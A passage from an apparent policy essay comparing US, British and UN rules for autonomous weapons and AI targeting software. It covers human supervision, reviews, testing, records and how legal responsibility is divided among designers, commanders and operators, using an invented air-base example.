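| Design | Operators can see the system's status and switch functions on and off | Operators can supervise, intervene and take manual control | No weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit; timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |
| Parameters | The weapon keeps to the time, area and other limits that commanders intend | The weapon operates within the law and the rules of engagement | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements; no significant changes by the system itself |
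| Single attacks | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same phrase, plus "ultimate human responsibility" | A person assesses the legal obligations |
| Monitoring | Staff watch for changes that call for new tests | Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | Staff review changes that significantly affect targeting |
| After a failure | Engineers test every change to the system | Records of how the system selected targets; a repository of incidents | States investigate possible violations and hold individuals accountable |

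Neither the directive nor the UN draft requires a person to approve each attack, and the Arms Control Association mentions no such rule in its account of the bill. The directive, the draft and the bill all rely heavily on design and limits, as Santoro would.

### The American directive

Even American officers have misunderstood the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's defences against small drones, said that a person had to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". Neither the 2012 version, which applied at the time, nor the 2023 version requires this authorisation.

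The directive leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, but it does explain that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk by never firing. This describes the trade-off between false engagements and missed threats without putting a number on it. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. An official in charge of research therefore comes closest to being responsible for choosing the balance, a choice Santoro considers a matter of policy.

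Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before fielding, they must verify that tests were realistic, that training is adequate, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that somebody will monitor it.

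The invented air base could probably skip both reviews. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they target equipment, not people. But the exemption depends on how the commander uses the weapon. If the crew went to the shelter and left the gun running, nobody would be supervising it, and the base would probably need senior approval.

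The senior review resembles individual approval, except that the officials approve a weapon instead of a strike. They have more than six seconds, but like people approving strikes, they depend on information from others and might approve too readily. Outsiders can't tell how often they reject a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson, asked about the process, refused to discuss any particular weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Congress has since taken an interest in these waivers, and LawAI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

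A weapon that has passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Smaller changes still need tests to show that "critical safety features" work as well as before. These rules might not catch the overnight update that raised the survey drone's score from 0.74 to 0.91. The stop button and the firing zone would still work, so a tester who checked only those would find nothing wrong. The tests would catch the change only if the Pentagon counted the balance of errors as a safety feature.

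The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram an AI weapon quickly to correct unexpected behaviour. A quick fix helps when a fault is causing false engagements, but it leaves less time for testing. In wartime, a commander who wants the system back quickly may see the tests as an obstacle.

The monitoring duty is useful but slow. It is meant to detect when a change in the system or its surroundings, including drift, calls for more testing. The directive doesn't specify how large a change should raise an alarm or how soon anyone must act. Any rule for a watch officer to restrict a sector within a minute would have to come from the base.

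### Software that picks targets

The biggest gap is in decision-support software. The directive doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons, so a program that ranks twenty suspicious buildings for an officer probably falls outside it. CSIS wants a revised directive to count such software as a weapon system in its own right.

This would bring the senior reviews and testing rules to the kind of software that US forces used in Iran. It might not have saved the school at Minab, because the reported fault was in a database that people had filled in, and a review of the AI model alone could have missed it. Reviewers would also have to check how old the data were and whether a correction in one program reached the others.

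The directive's definitions also make such failures hard to count. An "unintended engagement" is force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If an officer attacks a school in the false belief that it is a military building, the missile hits the building the officer chose. The attack could still reasonably be called unintended, because nobody meant to attack a school. A monitoring team that counted only weapons that missed or selected a different target would leave out some of the worst mistakes.

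### The revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. President Trump issued the memorandum on 5 June, so the deadline fell on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update.

The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it as needed. By that definition, a person can control a weapon without approving any of its attacks. The memorandum also requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without official knowledge and approval. That requirement would address the overnight update if it came from a supplier, but an officer could still approve a new version without understanding how it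 alters the scores.

The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads answerable "at every level of command", but only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It doesn't specify who answers when a weapon attacks the wrong target, and it gives nobody a right to sue the government. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it places accountability for military AI in the chain of command and not with outside regulators. Commanders know their operations best, but a commander who chose a threshold has an interest in how an inquiry judges it.

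### The Senate committee's bill

The committee's bill would turn much of the directive, including the review process, into law, which a future defence secretary could not repeal by signing a new policy. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

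The bill would create a central repository for reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If units reported near misses honestly, the repository would include some of the mistakes that crews catch, which the accident reports on Patriot and Aegis leave out. The Pentagon would also need to record how many objects each system handled to calculate an error rate.

The other provision would require records of the data and logic behind each target selection. These are easy to keep for a rule such as "below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second", but harder for a neural network. The base's log can include the survey drone's score of 0.74, but no simple explanation for it, so engineers would have to replay the case to look for one.

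The requirement for a fail-safe that restores manual control needs more care, because switching to manual control during a raid may let more drones through. The bill's requirement for adequate monitoring data is also hard to meet if the enemy jams the link to a drone. Congress would have to decide whether a weapon without a link breaks the rule or needs limits set before launch instead.

The committee's text mostly follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It also takes substantial parts from a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, whose Senate version is *S. 4682* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill on design and safety requirements, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the Coons–Reed language, which suggests that supervision and record-keeping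 have support in both parties.

The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has one section on policy for autonomous weapons and another on human oversight of the use of force. On 14 July a motion to move towards debating the bill failed, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60 to pass, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House passed its own version eight days later.

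On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, which they described as a product of the Senate committee's bill and the House's. Their announcement doesn't list what they kept, so it doesn't show whether the June rules on supervision, records and incidents survived. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones, the kind of system at the invented base.

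### Britain's broader rules

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout British defence, so it applies to a program that ranks buildings even if no one calls the program a weapon. It requires the main defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI, and requires teams to consider risks throughout a system's life cycle.

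British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which, like the American phrase, need not mean that an operator approves each attack. The American directive lists what named officials must verify, but it covers only some weapons. The British policy also covers logistics and office software, so its rules can't go into much detail about when a weapon may fire.

### The UN draft

The expert group's draft covers parameters more fully than either American text. It describes limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements as ways for people to anticipate and control a weapon's effects. But a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets, so a state can't avoid the rules by pointing to those limits.

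The invented air base would meet most of these limits. Its gun fires only inside a marked zone and the operator can stop it, but the commander has set no maximum number of engagements. A fixed cap could be dangerous because the gun might reach it during a raid. The commander could instead allow ten engagements without approval, then require an operator to approve further ones or renew the limit. This would also keep a faulty classifier from causing the gun to fire all night.

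The draft's wording on deactivation allows weapons that nobody can recall. Under the draft, states should ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for the weapon to destroy or disable itself. A loitering munition with no radio link could comply by shutting down after an hour. That would limit the harm, but it would not protect a civilian who walks up to the target after ten minutes.

The draft uses stronger wording for some measures than for others. It prohibits outright weapons that can't be used lawfully and says states "must" ensure individual accountability, but it uses "should" for limits on time, area and number, and for testing, training and measures against automation bias. The expert group also recorded that no part of the text had reached consensus until all of it had. The draft predates the final report the group adopted in September 2026, so some of the wording may have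 changed.

In November 2026, governments gave experts two years to draw up rules for autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be legally binding (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and restricts the rest.

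Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. A 2021 UN report described the possible autonomous use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a drone made by the Turkish company STM. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets, because it could attack without a data link to an operator. STM disputes this and says that a person carries out its precision strikes, according to Just Security. An inspector who examined the wreckage of such a drone would learn what it could do, but not necessarily which mode its operator had selected.

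### Weapons reviews

Older law already covers some of this. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, protects civilians in wars between states. Britain has joined it, but the United States and Türkiye have not. The United States does accept some of the same duties through customary law and its own policies.

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. Relatively few states are known to conduct these reviews systematically. The United States isn't bound by Article 36, but the American directive requires a similar legal review.

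Parameters complicate these reviews. Suppose lawyers approve the base's gun with a threshold of 0.9. At 0.3, the same gun might fire at almost anything that flies, and so fail to distinguish between targets. Reviewing the gun "in general" would leave the most important legal question to whoever adjusts the threshold at the time, so the lawyers would have to approve a range of settings and specify where they apply.

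Updates cause a similar problem. The UN draft would have states review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. The rule is sensible, but if a supplier sent out a new model every month, the lawyers and the testers they rely on would face twelve decisions a year for one weapon.

### Precautions before and during an attack

Article 57 covers the attack itself. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also give civilians effective warning unless circumstances prevent it. If it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, someone must cancel or suspend the attack.

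Lawyers disagree about whether this requires human judgment in each attack. Much of the dispute is about what counts as one attack. When the base's gun fires at twelve drones in a minute, one lawyer might count twelve attacks, each needing its own verification, while another might count a single defensive operation, which the commander judged beforehand by choosing the zone, the target types and the threshold.

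The argument for judging each attack separately is that the law's tests depend heavily on circumstances. Nobody can weigh the expected harm to civilians without some idea of which civilians are there. The Red Cross therefore argues that the people who use a weapon must be able to make these judgments about a specific attack.

The United States holds that the law binds people, not weapons, so a weapon need not make legal judgments as long as the people who use it can comply with the law. On this view, a commander can comply by restricting the weapon to a place and time in which the expected attacks would be lawful. The UN draft requires "a human" to assess the legal obligations, particularly as they concern the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, but doesn't specify when this must happen.

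The word "feasible" offers a better answer than either general position. When Britain joined the protocol, it said it understood the word to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Good settings and a working stop button may be all that is feasible when a person has six seconds for each drone. An officer who has a night to study a list of buildings can look at a recent photograph. The law may therefore require a person to check one attack and not another, depending on the time available and what the person could find out. The experiments on reviewers suggest that access to independent information also affects how useful such a check is.

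Under this reading, anyone who creates the time pressure has to justify it. A force that chooses to bomb a thousand buildings on the first day can't easily argue that it had no time to check them, unless waiting would have seriously harmed it. At Minab, the question would be why commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data when fresh images could have shown a school.

The duty to cancel also gives monitoring some legal weight, because a mistake can "become apparent" only if somebody can notice it. A force should not be able to escape the duty by looking away, and that excuse is hard to defend when Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians. A force that could watch a weapon and chooses not to should have to explain why. It has a better excuse if the enemy has jammed its link to the weapon, but only if it planned for that loss.

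### Spreading responsibility

If judgment moves from the operator to designers and commanders, responsibility should move with it. Santoro's approach implies graduated responsibility, in which each person answers for their own decisions in proportion to their influence.

Suppose the gun at the base kills a paraglider pilot. The engineers had included no paragliders in the training recordings. The testers put this gap on a list of known weaknesses. The commander lowered the threshold to 0.7 without reading the list. The watch officer saw two odd labels that evening and let them pass. The operator had six seconds to veto the shot but did not veto it.

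Graduated responsibility helps here because an inquiry can ask each person about something they decided. The engineers may have had a good reason for leaving paragliders out, such as a contract for a base in a desert. The commander had the most relevant warning and ignored it. The operator's share of the responsibility might be close to zero. An inquiry that asked only who had failed to press the button would miss all of this, and the next commander would repeat the mistake.

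Dividing responsibility among five people may leave no one responsible. Each can blame someone else, and none of them intended to harm anybody. That makes prosecution harder, because war crimes generally require intent or, in some courts, recklessness. A commander can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but a gun isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. In a harder example from Just Security, a commander approves a drone swarm's attack on one formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks and break the law, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible.

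Suing the designers is also difficult. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the victims sued both the US government and companies that built the Aegis system. An American appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), largely because the killings arose from combat, and no court examined whether better displays would have saved the aircraft. The United States later agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

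But a captain did approve the shot in that case, so it does not show that individual approval makes somebody answerable. People also approved the Kabul strike, and in December 2021 the Pentagon decided to punish none of them. Central Command disciplined nobody for the loss of Lieutenant White's jet in 2003. The gap in accountability is older than AI and has often appeared when a person approved the shot. Critics of Santoro can fairly argue that spreading decisions may widen the gap, but they can't assume that a human in the loop closes it.

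American law gives designers one useful incentive, a reason to tell the government about weaknesses they know of. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some lawsuits over design faults if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. The rule works less well when a company avoids learning about the dangers.

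### The moral crumple zone

The opposite fear is that responsibility lands on the person with the least control rather than disappearing. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", which is also the paper's title. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a badly designed automated system, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which the crew suddenly had to take over from automation.

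The air defence cases give this idea some support. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the 2003 shootdown of an F/A-18, and the Navy's press release on the Gettysburg listed only human causes even though the ship's equipment was faulty.

Other cases fit the scapegoating pattern less well. The Navy's inquiry did not blame the captain of the Vincennes, and British investigators traced the Tornado's loss to causes well beyond the battery's crew. Two or three cases on each side are too few to show how common scapegoating is, but they do show that investigators can look beyond the operator if someone asks them to.

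Operators who supervise with a veto are at particular risk of unfair blame. The operator at the base had six seconds, a misleading label and no camera view, and so had very little real power to save the paraglider pilot. A hostile lawyer could still say that the operator "allowed" the shot, because the operator had the formal power to stop it. Boardman and McNeish's conditions for control would make a fairer test. Before blaming operators, an inquiry should establish that they had time to act, understood the situation and could predict what the system would do. If they didn't, the inquiry should turn to whoever designed the job.

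The same test would prevent senior people from using graduated responsibility as an excuse. A commander who sets a threshold has the time, staff and authority to find out how many false engagements to expect. If the base had required the commander to sign for both the setting and that expected number, the commander couldn't later claim that the software had made the decision. The psychological evidence suggests that signing might also make commanders feel more responsible, since the health professionals who gave software advance instructions felt little responsibility for the results.

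The records in the Senate committee's bill would cover only part of this chain. A log of target selections shows what the system did at 9:14 p.m., but an inquiry into the paraglider pilot's death would also need the testers' list, proof that the commander had received it, and the reasons for the lower threshold. The UN draft's call for a "responsible chain of command and control" implies such records but doesn't specify them.

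### Duties without testers

Many of these duties depend on tests. Commanders can't choose a sensible threshold, lawyers can't review a weapon and inquiries can't judge a designer unless somebody has measured how the system behaves. In the Pentagon, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for much of the independent testing. Under the directive, the office develops standards for realistic tests and for data collection after fielding. It approves test plans for major programmes and evaluates whether weapons under its oversight have met the standards.

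The Senate committee would rely on the same office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against an adaptive enemy. But the Pentagon's budget request for the coming year proposed to cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered it in May 2025 to shed about half its staff. These cuts conflict with the committee's plan. AI weapons need more testing than older ones because a classifier can change every month, while a missile design may stay the same for years.

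The armed services run many of the trials themselves, so a smaller oversight budget doesn't reduce the number of trials by the same amount. But in the van example, testers would need about 1,900 trials without a mistake to confirm the rate of 1.6 false engagements per 1,000 harmless vans. With a third as many trials, they could at best show a rate below about 4.8 in 1,000. A commander who wanted the original assurance would have to wait three times as long, and if the supplier updated the model every month, each new version would arrive before testers had finished testing the last.

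Simulation can make up some of the difference, and the directive encourages automated tools where feasible. The White House memorandum also orders officials to prepare standard methods for testing AI, and its planned roadmap for computing should include an AI test range. But the range depends on funding from Congress, and standard methods will help little if too few people have the skill to apply them.

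The negotiated defence bill has several sections on testing, including one on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, and another that provides for a "test and evaluation repository" and regional test hubs. The House Armed Services Committee describes the repository in its own version of the bill as a central record of facilities across the country, including universities and private companies, where the military could test weapons. The repository in the negotiated bill is not the incident repository from the Senate committee's June bill. More places to test would help, although companies that test weapons may also hope to sell them.

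The Senate committee's bill would also create a combatant command for drones and other robotic systems, with some authority to do its own testing, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). People who will use a weapon know what a realistic test looks like and have good reason to want a weapon that works, but they may also be in a hurry to get it. An independent office is freer to report that a popular weapon isn't ready, but only if it has enough staff to find out.
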